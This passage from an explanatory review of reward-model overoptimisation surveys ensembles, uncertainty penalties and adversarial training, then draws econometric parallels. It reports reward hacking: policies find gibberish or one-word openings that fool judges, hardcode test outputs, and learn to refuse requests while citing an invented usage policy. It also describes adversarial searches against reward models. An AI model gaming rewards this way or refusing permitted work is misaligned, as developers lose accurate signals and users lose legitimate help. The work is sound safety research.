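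Later experiments have been less favourable to ensembles, even with gold models. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against ensembles of four reward models, using the same two cautious rules, and still saw overoptimisation. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from one network. They made eight copies of some of its layers, let the copies specialise during training and then averaged them. The merged model usually led to higher gold scores than ensembles of four, but those scores also fell after peaking.

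*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit when several language models judged a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems. Using several judges made the reward smoother than using one. But with long training, the combined reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, so the policy had learned to exploit the whole group of judges.

### What a panel of judges is worth

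Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for what averaging can remove. Suppose judge j's score for an answer is

true quality + c + uⱼ,

where c is an error common to all the judges and uⱼ is that judge's own error. If these errors are independent of one another, then for J judges

variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u),

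where disagreement means the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. The common error c does not appear in the second formula. If both kinds of error have a variance of 1, a panel of five has an error variance of 1.2 and an expected disagreement of 0.8. If the variance of the common error rises to 10, the panel's error variance rises to 10.2, but its disagreement stays at 0.8. The opposite can happen too. Judges with large errors of their own will disagree a lot, although their average may be quite accurate.

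Afrin and Shihab prove that, without outside evidence or further assumptions, no calculation on judges' scores can identify an error that all the judges share. For example, if five judges each give an answer a score of 2, its true quality may be 2, or it may be 0 with every judge scoring it 2 points too high.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy reward is close enough to the gold reward on the initial policy's answers, the gain from optimising the proxy carries over to the gold reward. The paper uses this to explain why averaging reward models from different training runs helps, and derives how fast the average converges as more models are added. But the average can only converge to the mean over training runs, which still contains any error the runs share.

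For judges with equally large errors and an average correlation of ρ between them, a panel of J is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four real reward models was worth only about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

They also tested panels of up to five reward models on school mathematics, with 32 answers per problem and 120 test problems. The mean score of all five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overstated the quality of its choices less. The minimum score and the variance penalty each picked a correct answer for 10.8% of problems, and the mean did for 10.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. Only 3% of the answers were correct because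 the model that wrote them was weak, so this is a poor test of which rule is best.

A stronger outside judge is an imperfect check on a panel because it also makes errors. When its score is too low, every panel member appears too high at once, which looks exactly like a shared error. Two outside judges with independent errors would solve the problem, since errors made by only one of them would cancel out of the calculation. Afrin and Shihab tried using two reward models from different families as the outside judges. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers have no answer key to use instead.

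### Other measures of uncertainty

Disagreement between separately trained networks is only one way to estimate uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four cheaper ones:

- an ensemble of small networks that share one language model's internal representation of the answer;
- an ensemble of lightweight adapters, each of which adjusts the whole language model;
- random dropout, which switches off part of a network's final representation and measures how much the implied reward changes;
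- a Bayesian linear layer, which calculates how precisely the data determine the final layer's weights.

*RewardUQ* found no method consistently best on a measure that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the method. The small networks and the Bayesian layer, for example, did much better on top of a model that was already a trained reward model. *RewardUQ* tested the methods on a fixed benchmark and deliberately left out policy optimisation, so its results can't show which estimate would hold up best when a policy is optimised against the reward model.

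The Bayesian layer deserves a closer look because its uncertainty grows as an answer moves away from the data. It represents an answer by a list of numbers z and calculates

uncertainty = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z),

where H adds up, over all the training comparisons, how much the two answers differed in each direction. A direction in which answers rarely differed gets a high uncertainty.

This still assumes that the score is a linear function of z. In the straight-line example, suppose z is the length in hundreds of words and there are 10,000 comparisons between answers that differ by 100 words. Then H is about 10,000, and the uncertainty at 800 words is 8/√10,000, or 0.08, but the actual error is still 2.5. More data of the same kind would lower the estimated uncertainty without changing the error.

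### Lowering scores where data are missing

The alternative to measuring disagreement is to check whether the reward model's training data includes anything like the answer. A pessimistic method gives lower scores to answers unlike that data, on the principle that a high score without similar examples to support it is more likely to be an error than a correct judgement of a new kind of good answer.

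Dai and colleagues apply this to each token the policy writes. Besides scoring answers, their reward model learns to predict the next token in the answers it was trained on. If the policy writes a token that this predictor rates as impossible at that point, the answer counts as unsupported. Unsupported answers became more common during ordinary training. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported answers, but on only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones.

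Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation, changes the value estimates used in reinforcement learning, which predict how much reward will follow from each token. An unsupported token gets the lowest possible value, so the policy learns to avoid it. Supported tokens keep their usual values once the policy has stopped using unsupported ones. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages good answers that are unlike the initial policy's, even if the reward model has plenty of data on them. In experiments with three sizes of reward model, the gold score kept rising under the new method, while most of the alternatives, including both ensembles, overoptimised.

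Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the reward model being right wherever it has data, and that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answers. Another possible gap is that the test checks one token at a time. An 800-word answer may contain no surprising token and still be far longer than anything in the training data.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism to best-of-n sampling. They train a small network P to reproduce the reward model's internal features T on typical answers from the policy. The network does this badly on unusual answers, so they use its error as a penalty:

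cautious score = r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

They trained P only on answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), then tested it on other problems from that benchmark, on harder mathematics and on a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each method picked a correct answer from 512 candidates.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
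|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty always helped, but picking the most typical answer regardless of its score (last column) did almost as well as the combined method on GSM8K and better on the other two. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for avoiding unusual answers than for the idea that a penalty makes this reward model useful. Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In an example from the paper, the answer the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, while the penalty favoured a short, correct answer in that format.

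A more elaborate version of P reproduced the reward model's features with about half the error but led to slightly worse choices, because it was also accurate on unusual answers. Using the features of a random network instead worked much less well. Because P is trained on the policy's own answers, it measures distance from what the policy usually writes, which may not match what the reward model was trained on. The penalty also lowers the score of a better answer if that answer is unusual. This matters little in school mathematics, where correct answers tend to look alike, but could matter more in creative writing.

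Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping a policy close to familiar text in one stage of training can increase the damage from optimising it against reward models in the next. They first trained a policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, with three strengths of penalty for moving away from its starting point, and then optimised each version against an ensemble of three reward models. Their measure of damage adds up the periods in which the proxy reward, relative to its starting value, was ahead of accuracy on GSM8K. It rose from 31.1 with the weakest penalty to 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest.

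The evidence for this paradox is weak. There were only three settings, and the second-stage penalty increased with the first-stage penalty, so their effects are hard to separate. For most of the training the proxy reward was behind accuracy, and the damage measure excludes those periods. With the weakest penalty the gap reached about minus three million, which suggests division by a starting value close to zero. The proposed cause is that a strong penalty makes the policy's answers less varied, but the measured variety was almost the same in all three settings, and the paper's derivation implies that a stronger penalty increases it. The ensemble did disagree slightly more about the most conservative policy's answers, even though those answers were closer to the reward models' training data. If that result holds up in larger experiments, disagreement can increase as answers get closer to the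 training data.

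## How badly can a reward model misjudge inputs found by deliberate search?

In one of the worst errors found so far, the top-ranked reward model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark scored meaningless strings far above answers by GPT-5. A policy trained only to find a reward model's errors wrote the strings. This kind of deliberate search can find errors that a test on ordinary answers would almost never reveal.

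### Searching with two reward models

Disagreement between reward models can guide such a search. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking policy against a target reward model. The policy received the highest reward for answers that the target scored above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt and that a second reward model scored very low. Rewarding high target scores alone would not have steered the policy towards bad answers, since good answers also score well.

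They tested this method, called Adv-RM, on three reward models that did well on RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's answer above another answer that people thought was better. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with Adv-RM and with two simpler methods. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other continued normal policy training for three times as long as it took to get the best results.

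| Target | Synonyms | Prolonged training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The Skywork reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B gave them to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another. This helps a search that looks for disagreement between two reward models, but Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that such a search can miss any error both models share.

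### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Adv-RM's attacker wrote mostly recognisable language. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) instead used a fixed substitution to replace the attacker's tokens with others, so the reward model received meaningless text. The attacker learned only from the score. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Li and colleagues used in their experiments on length.

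They tested two substitutions, here called A and B, on 100 prompts with eight outputs each.

| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Substitution B, before the search | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Substitution A, after the search | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Substitution B, after the search | 43.78 | 100% |

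One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's output was a jumble of programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages. The reward model gave it 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63. On average, the best gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by 26.3 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies that a person would choose GPT-5's answer about four times in a trillion.

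Unfamiliarity alone does not explain these high scores, because random tokens are also unfamiliar and scored about 21 points below GPT-5's answers. With substitution B, the text was already gibberish before the search and scored even lower than random tokens. The substitution stayed the same throughout, so the 62-point rise came from the search. A second reward model, built on Qwen3, gave similar results. GPT-5's answers averaged 8.12 and random tokens −7.94, while optimised gibberish averaged 16.86 and 14.81 with the two substitutions.

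Other neural networks also tend to give moderate outputs for unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across eight data sets, predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. The reward model's scores for random tokens fit this pattern fairly well. Among eight random strings for the same prompt, the lowest score averaged −4.16 and the highest −2.33.

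But this describes inputs that nobody selected for their scores. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10^10,000 strings of 2,048 tokens. Even if a reward model overrated only one string in 10^100, there would be more than 10^9,900 overrated strings. A search can work towards them in steps, starting with strings that score −15 instead of −18. Testing a reward model on random gibberish therefore tells a developer very little about the gibberish that a search could find.

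Checking parts of a text can also miss the problem. When Zhang and colleagues cut substitution A's outputs from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the average score fell from above 30 to about 7.

### Are these inputs artificial?

In two ways, the gibberish experiment was unlike normal training: it had no KL penalty, and the substitution took the search outside natural language. Both differences matter. Suppose the initial policy gave each token of a gibberish text a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always wrote this 2,048-token text would have a KL divergence of about 14,000 nats. With β = 0.1, it would pay a penalty of 1,400 points to gain 26. With β = 0.001, the penalty would be only 14 points and the gibberish would be worth writing. (The true divergence could be much lower, because repeated tokens are easy to predict.)

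Some developers use no penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent examples. Even without a penalty, a policy would still have to find the gibberish, and it normally starts from fluent text. When Li and colleagues trained policies against the same Skywork model in the usual way, answers became much longer, but the larger policy's benchmark scores improved. In Bukharin and colleagues' comparison, prolonged training also found far fewer errors than Adv-RM did.

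The gibberish shows how large a reward model's errors can be, even when the model ranks at the top of a benchmark, but not how often normal training reaches errors of that size.

Normal training can, however, find plain-language inputs that a reward model badly misjudges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a language model judged whether a policy's answers matched a reference solution. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct. In a separate test on school mathematics, the same judge accepted the single word "Solution" as a correct answer to 90.5% of problems. Many normal answers begin with phrases like these, so the policy only had to learn to stop early.

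A reward model can resist a deliberate search and still fail in normal training. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution, by searching for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. The best string against a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model raised the average score on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The search failed against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the longest string slightly lowered the score.

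They then trained a policy against each reward model with GRPO. With the Qwen model, scores reached the maximum within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. This scored well because the reward model penalises wrong steps, and an answer with no mathematical claims contains none. With the Skywork model, scores rose above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. The string search used only eight problems, with eight to check it. The policy was also too weak to solve most of the competition problems it trained on, so it had little chance of earning a high score by solving them.

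A stronger judge may make the same mistake as the reward model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a judge that reasons before scoring. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold judge. The policy learned to refuse requests, cite an invented usage policy as the reason, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. Both judges gave these answers high scores. So did GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark, where the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons.

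The researchers used no KL penalty in these runs because they had not seen one improve performance. The gold judge's scores rose along with the training judge's, so anyone relying on the gold scores would have counted the runs as a success. The researchers discovered the trick by reading the answers.

### Does adversarial training close the gap?

Adversarial training adds the errors found by search, correctly labelled, to the reward model's training data. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs, each with an ordinary answer as the winner and an attacker's answer as the loser. They needed no new human labels because the attacker's answers were almost always worse. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

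They did this with reward models of 8 billion parameters, not with the three leading models they had attacked. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, but policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. In experiments with a gold reward model, the best quality reached during training rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality declined less afterwards. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another. The whole procedure took three times as much computation as standard RLHF.

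Adv-RM's own attack stopped working, but this is weak evidence that few errors remained, because a different search might find others. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested Adv-RM on three known problems. The table gives the results for a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters. Code gaming means passing the visible tests by a trick, such as writing the expected outputs into the program.

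| | Before reinforcement learning | Standard reward model | Adv-RM | Beigi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Average length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM prevented about 60% of the increase in sycophancy, 72% of the increase in length and 39% of the increase in code gaming. Beigi and colleagues attribute the rest to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models learned from the same data.

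Their method trains an attacker and a detector against each other. The detector reads the reward model's internal activations, and during policy training it reduces the reward for answers that look like exploits. When they instead retrained the reward model on the attacker's answers, without the detector, sycophancy was 43.1%. They argue that retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. But their detector also stays fixed during policy training, so a policy could in principle learn to get around it too. They expect the detector to hold up because it was trained against an attacker that was trying to evade it.

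Adversarial training can also make errors harder to find without removing them. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited answers that people had rejected, step by step, to make them outscore the preferred answer. They compared a standard reward model with one trained against several kinds of attack at once. The table shows how often each attack succeeded within 512 steps, with the average number of steps in brackets (failed attacks count as 512).

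| Kind of edit | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Plausible swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |

Plausible swaps still almost always worked, though they took more steps. Policies benefited modestly from the more robust reward model. With the weaker of two KL penalties, a language-model judge preferred answers from the policy trained on it in 46.3% of comparisons, and answers from the standard policy in 42.6%.

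The most encouraging evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who retrained a judge on 20,000 openings cut from longer answers and labelled as wrong. The judge then almost never accepted any of the ten empty answers they tested. None of these had appeared in the new training data, so the judge must have learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. They also showed that new phrases that fool judges are easy to find automatically. For example, GPT-4o accepted "mental process" as a correct answer to 16.1% of school mathematics problems, but it had not been retrained in this way.

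Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also found that the benefits of retraining can extend beyond the training examples. They used a reward model's scores to steer a language model towards fluent answers that the reward model misjudged, including good answers that it scored too low. Reward models retrained on these answers were, on average, less affected by padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings. Pathmanathan and Huang present the method as one to combine with others.

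In these experiments, adversarial training reduced the errors it targeted and some related ones, and delayed the decline in quality during policy training. None of the experiments shows that a new, unrestricted search would fail to find inputs the reward model misjudges. Zhang and colleagues leave adversarial training on their gibberish to future work, so it is not yet known whether it would eliminate strings that outscore GPT-5 or just lead the search to different ones.

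## Did econometric estimation of utility meet this problem?

A reward model scores any string of text, so a search can cover an enormous number of outputs whose scores may be wrong. An economist's model of what people value usually takes only a few numbers as input, such as a price and a journey time. But both use the same formula to link values to choices, and governments and companies have long used fitted models of choice and demand to set taxes, fares and prices.

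### The same formula

In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden set out the logit model of choice. Each option has a utility, which is a weighted sum of a few attributes, plus a random term for whatever the economist can't observe. People choose the option with the highest total. Suppose that for commuters

utility = −0.04 × minutes − 0.20 × pounds.

A train that takes 30 minutes and costs £6 has a utility of −2.4, and a bus that takes 50 minutes and costs £3 has a utility of −2.6. If the random terms follow a particular skewed bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, the share of commuters who take the train is

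e^(−2.4) / (e^(−2.4) + e^(−2.6)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) = σ(0.2), or about 55%.

The middle expression comes from dividing the top and bottom by e^(−2.4). It is the Bradley-Terry formula with utilities in place of scores. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, therefore describes the preference model used in RLHF as a binary logit, and adds that the model identifies differences in reward only where the comparisons provide coverage.

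The weights in a utility formula mean something on their own. In this example a minute is worth 0.04/0.20 = £0.20, so commuters would pay £12 to save an hour. Economists usually want numbers like this. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) writes that econometricians typically estimate a limited set of utility parameters, under strict conditions that make them identifiable, while language model alignment aims to find the best policy. A developer cares about which texts a reward model scores highest and has little interest in any single weight.

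### A perfect fit with the wrong rewards

In 1987 John Rust extended the logit model to choices with lasting effects. In his model, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to, and the logit formula converts these values into choice probabilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that a widely used machine learning method for inferring rewards from behaviour gives the same probabilities.

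In Rawat's running example, a manager decides each period whether to keep or replace an engine. A good engine earns 1 per period and a worn one earns 0.2. Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and provides a good one for the next period. A good engine has a 50% chance of wearing out each period, and rewards lose 10% of their value for each period of delay. Without the random terms, replacing a worn engine is worth 4.31 in the long run and keeping it for another period is worth 4.08, so the manager replaces it despite the immediate cost.

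An economist who sees only the manager's decisions has to work backwards to the rewards, and more than one set of rewards will fit:

| Decision | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a good engine | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Replace a good engine | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Keep a worn engine | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Replace a worn engine | −0.50 | −1.50 |

Both columns lead to exactly the same behaviour. The alternative comes from a general rule that Rawat and Rust give. Take any function h of the engine's state, and add to each reward

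0.9 × (the average of h in the next period) − (h now).

The additions cancel out over time, so no decision changes. In the table, h = 1 means a worn engine and h = 0 means a good one.

Now suppose the manager has to buy a cheaper make of engine that has an 80% chance of wearing out each period. Under the true rewards, the manager still replaces worn engines, but the model with the alternative rewards predicts that the manager will run them for ever. Even unlimited records from the old engines could not show that this prediction was wrong.

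Economists call this the identification problem and have studied it since at least the early 1990s. They usually deal with it by assuming either a formula with few parameters or a known reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that if the second assumption is wrong, the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still give wrong rewards and wrong predictions. Watching the manager with two sufficiently different makes of engine would help more, since it can determine the rewards up to a constant.

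The difficulty resembles the reward model's, because a perfect fit to the data leaves important values undetermined. But the arrival of the new engines is a passive shift, like machine-translating the summaries that a reward model scores, because the engines did not arrive as a result of the economist's model overestimating their value.

### How far economists move from their data

Some uses of a fitted utility model stay close to the data. A price elasticity, for example, is the percentage change in demand when a price rises by 1%. For the train it is −0.20 × 6 × (1 − 0.55), or about −0.54. Economists can also compare an elasticity with published estimates. *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification* (Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2019) cites a review of 1,851 published elasticities with an average of −2.62, half of them between −1 and −3, so an estimate of −40 would look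 suspicious. A reward model developer has no comparable range of plausible scores for an unfamiliar text.

Welfare calculations in the logit model use the average value of having both options, which is log(e^(utility of train) + e^(utility of bus)) plus a constant. Cutting the train fare by £1 raises this value by 0.115, and dividing by the weight on money gives a benefit of about £0.57 per trip. This is plausible because a little over half of commuters take the train and save the full £1.

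Forecasts for policies without a precedent go much further. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little over time to show directly what a lower one would do. According to Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

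This is optimisation against a fitted model, so the optimizer's curse applies. The economists, though, compared combinations of a few tax rates, and anyone can read the winning plan and ask whether it makes sense. If the model is wrong about how Danes respond to much cheaper cars, the forecast will be wrong too, but a comparison of tax rates can't produce anything like the gibberish that outscored GPT-5.

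### What Lucas objected to

The best-known warning about acting on a fitted economic model comes from Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). His target was not McFadden's kind of model but the large models that economists used to forecast inflation, output and employment. He wrote their general form as

next state of the economy = F(current state, policy, θ, random shocks),

where θ stands for the estimated parameters. To evaluate a policy, economists changed the policy term and kept θ fixed. Lucas argued that θ depends on how people make decisions, that their decisions depend on what they expect, and that their expectations depend on the government's policy. A new policy therefore changes θ itself.

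Lucas objected that a policy change alters the true relation, so even a perfect estimate of the earlier relation would give wrong forecasts after the change. He stated explicitly that his objection did not rest on errors in the estimates.

His example of inflation and output shows how. Suppose output rises above its trend by half of any unexpected inflation. While people expect 2% inflation, a year of 4% inflation raises output 1% above its trend. A government that sees this steady trade-off in its records may decide to keep inflation at 4%. Once people expect 4%, that inflation no longer raises output above its trend.

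For a tax credit on investment, Lucas calculated the size of the error. Earlier estimates by Hall and Jorgenson treated every tax change as permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to bring their purchases forward. In Lucas's model, the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d),

where r is the cost of capital, d is the rate at which equipment wears out, p is the chance that an existing credit continues next year, and q is the chance that an absent one returns. Lucas took r = 0.14 and d = 0.15. If the credit is permanent once it starts and firms never expected it (p = 1, q = 0), the expression equals 0.29. If it typically lasts one year and stays away for five (p = 0, q = 0.2), it equals 1.31, so the effect is about 4.5 times as large.

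The critique resembles the failure of reward models in two ways. First, Lucas accepted that the big models forecast well over short periods, but argued that this was no evidence of their value for choosing policies. Held-out accuracy falsely reassures a reward model's developer in the same way. Second, in the inflation example, the government chooses its policy because the fitted relation predicts a good outcome, and the relation then stops holding.

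The cause is different, though. When a policy learns to write padded 800-word answers, careful judges may rate such answers just as they would have before training. In that case, only the estimate of the reward is wrong, because the true reward has not changed. A perfect estimate of the true reward would solve the developer's problem, but a perfect estimate of the old trade-off would not have helped the government. Lucas's argument also does not depend on a search that favours errors, because firms respond to a temporary tax credit in the same way however the government chose it.

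Lucas's argument would apply to RLHF if policies changed what people value. Suppose readers grew tired of bulleted lists because every chatbot wrote them. The true reward of a list would then fall, and older comparisons would reflect a standard people no longer held.

Economists who estimate utility see their work partly as an answer to the Lucas critique. People's preferences should stay the same when a tax changes their behaviour, so a model built on preferences has a better chance of predicting the new behaviour. But the engine example shows that behaviour alone may not reveal those preferences.

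### An airline that learns from its own mistakes

Airline booking provides a closer precedent, because customers' preferences stay fixed and the seller's model is wrong. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, studied an airline that sells the same seats at a full fare and a cheap fare. Before each flight it reserves some seats for full-fare customers. It uses a standard formula, Littlewood's rule, which says to reserve L seats, where

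P(full-fare demand is at most L) = 1 − (cheap fare / full fare).

The rule compares a guaranteed sale at the cheap fare with a possible later sale at the full fare. It works if full-fare customers never buy cheap tickets, but has problems when some customers will take either and prefer the cheaper one.

Suppose a plane has 100 seats, the full fare is £200 and the cheap fare is £100. Each flight has 40 business travellers who buy only full-fare tickets and 50 flexible travellers who buy a cheap ticket if one is left and otherwise pay the full fare. The cheap fare is half the full fare, so under Littlewood's rule the airline should reserve enough full-fare seats to meet the median of its demand forecast. The airline uses full-fare sales on the last flight as its forecast and starts by reserving 90 seats.

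| Flight | Seats reserved | Full-fare tickets sold | Cheap tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 10 | £17,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 70 | 20 | £16,000 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 30 | £15,000 |
| 4 | 60 | 50 | 40 | £14,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 50 | £13,000 |
| 6 | 40 | 40 | 50 | £13,000 |

On the first flight, ten flexible travellers buy cheap tickets. The airline interprets the lower full-fare sales as lower demand and releases ten more cheap seats, which ten more flexible travellers buy. The process stops when all 50 flexible travellers fly cheaply. The airline then forecasts 40 full-fare sales and makes 40, so its forecast looks perfect. If it had offered no cheap tickets, it would have earned £18,000.

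Kleywegt and colleagues simulated an example with random arrivals, and it ends even worse. The cheap fare is 70% of the full fare, and on average 50 customers want only cheap tickets, 50 are flexible and 50 want only full-fare tickets. The best choice is to reserve 95 of the 100 seats for full-fare customers. An airline that wrongly assumes there are no flexible customers, and never updates its forecast, would reserve 70. An airline that starts by reserving all 100 and updates after every flight ends up reserving none, the worst possible choice. With these numbers, revenue per flight works out at between 96 and 97 full fares for the best choice, about 91 for the airline that never updates, and about 71 for the one that does.

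Updating on new sales data made the airline's decision worse, whereas new comparisons corrected the reward model in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. The comparisons helped because they directly measured whether a judge preferred the agent's new behaviour. The airline's sales records counted the people who paid the full fare while cheap seats were on sale, but the airline needed to know how many would have paid it if there had been no cheap seats.

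Kleywegt and colleagues gave conditions under which the number of reserved seats converges, often downwards, and noted that some people in the industry already knew of the effect. They did not measure it at a real airline. They also noted that most published models of this kind describe total demand for each ticket rather than how an individual chooses among the tickets on offer. McFadden's model describes those choices, and an airline with an accurate model of that kind would have expected flexible travellers to switch, so this failure came from not estimating utility at all.

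### Why a wrong model can still find the right price

A wrong model doesn't always lead to a bad decision, even when a seller keeps refitting it. Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, studied a seller who assumes that demand falls linearly with price when the true relationship is curved. In each round the seller charges two nearby prices, fits a line to the resulting sales, and moves to the price that would maximise revenue if the line were correct.

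Write D(p) for true demand at price p and D′(p) for its slope. If the two prices are very close and sales have no random variation, the fitted line touches the true curve at p. The best price for that line is

next price = p/2 − D(p) / (2D′(p)).

The price stops moving only when D(p) + p·D′(p) = 0. The left-hand side is the slope of true revenue, p·D(p), so the seller stops at the price that maximises true revenue. Until then, every step is in the direction of higher true revenue. The line is inaccurate at distant prices, but it matches the height and slope of true demand at the current price, which is all the seller needs to choose a direction.

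In one of their examples, true demand at price p is e^(−0.5p) and the best price is 2. The formula for the next price becomes p/2 + 1, so a seller who starts at 4.50 moves to 3.25, 2.63, 2.31 and 2.16, halving the distance to the best price each time.

Besbes and Zeevi prove that the price converges to the best one under these main conditions:

- The demand curve must not bend too sharply. The quantity D·|D″| / (2D′²), where D″ is the rate at which the slope changes, has to stay below 1. It is always 0.5 for exponential curves like the one in the example.
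- The gap between the two test prices must shrink to zero, but slowly enough, given the number of sales at each price, that random variation doesn't hide the slope.
- The seller fits each line only to the latest round of sales.

With suitable settings, the total revenue lost over T periods grows no faster than (log T)²·√T. Even a seller who knows that demand is a straight line can't, in general, make the loss grow more slowly than √T, so the wrong model costs little in the long run. In simulations of 1,000 periods, a version of the method that fitted the line to all past sales earned 87% to 95% of the best possible revenue when demand was a straight line, 89% to 97% when it was exponential and 80% to 96% when it followed a logit curve.

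The method fails if the line has only one adjustable number. Suppose the seller in the earlier example knows that demand would be 1 at a price of zero, fixes that end of the line and estimates only the slope. The price then settles where true demand equals 0.5, at 1.39 instead of 2, and the seller loses about 6% of the best possible revenue. As with the airline, the forecast is exactly right at the price where the seller settles. For some other demand curves the price never settles, and the seller may wrongly conclude that the market keeps changing.

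Keeping all the old data worked well in those simulations, which started from a price of 1, but it can do harm. When Besbes and Zeevi again fitted the line to every sale since the start, but with an initial price of 4.50, the most common price after 10,000 periods was 2.75. Sales at the early, high prices had kept the line from matching the slope of the curve near the current price.

The successful version resembles RLHF in which developers retrain the reward model in every round on the policy's latest outputs. But a price can only go up or down, so two test prices are enough to find the right direction, while a text can change in far more ways than any set of comparisons could test.

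### Random prices as a repair

Comparing two prices requires demand to stay otherwise the same while the seller tries both. Nambiar and colleagues studied the more common case in which demand changes from week to week, the seller adjusts the price in response, and the model describes those changes imperfectly. The price then becomes correlated with the model's errors, so a standard regression misestimates the effect of price.

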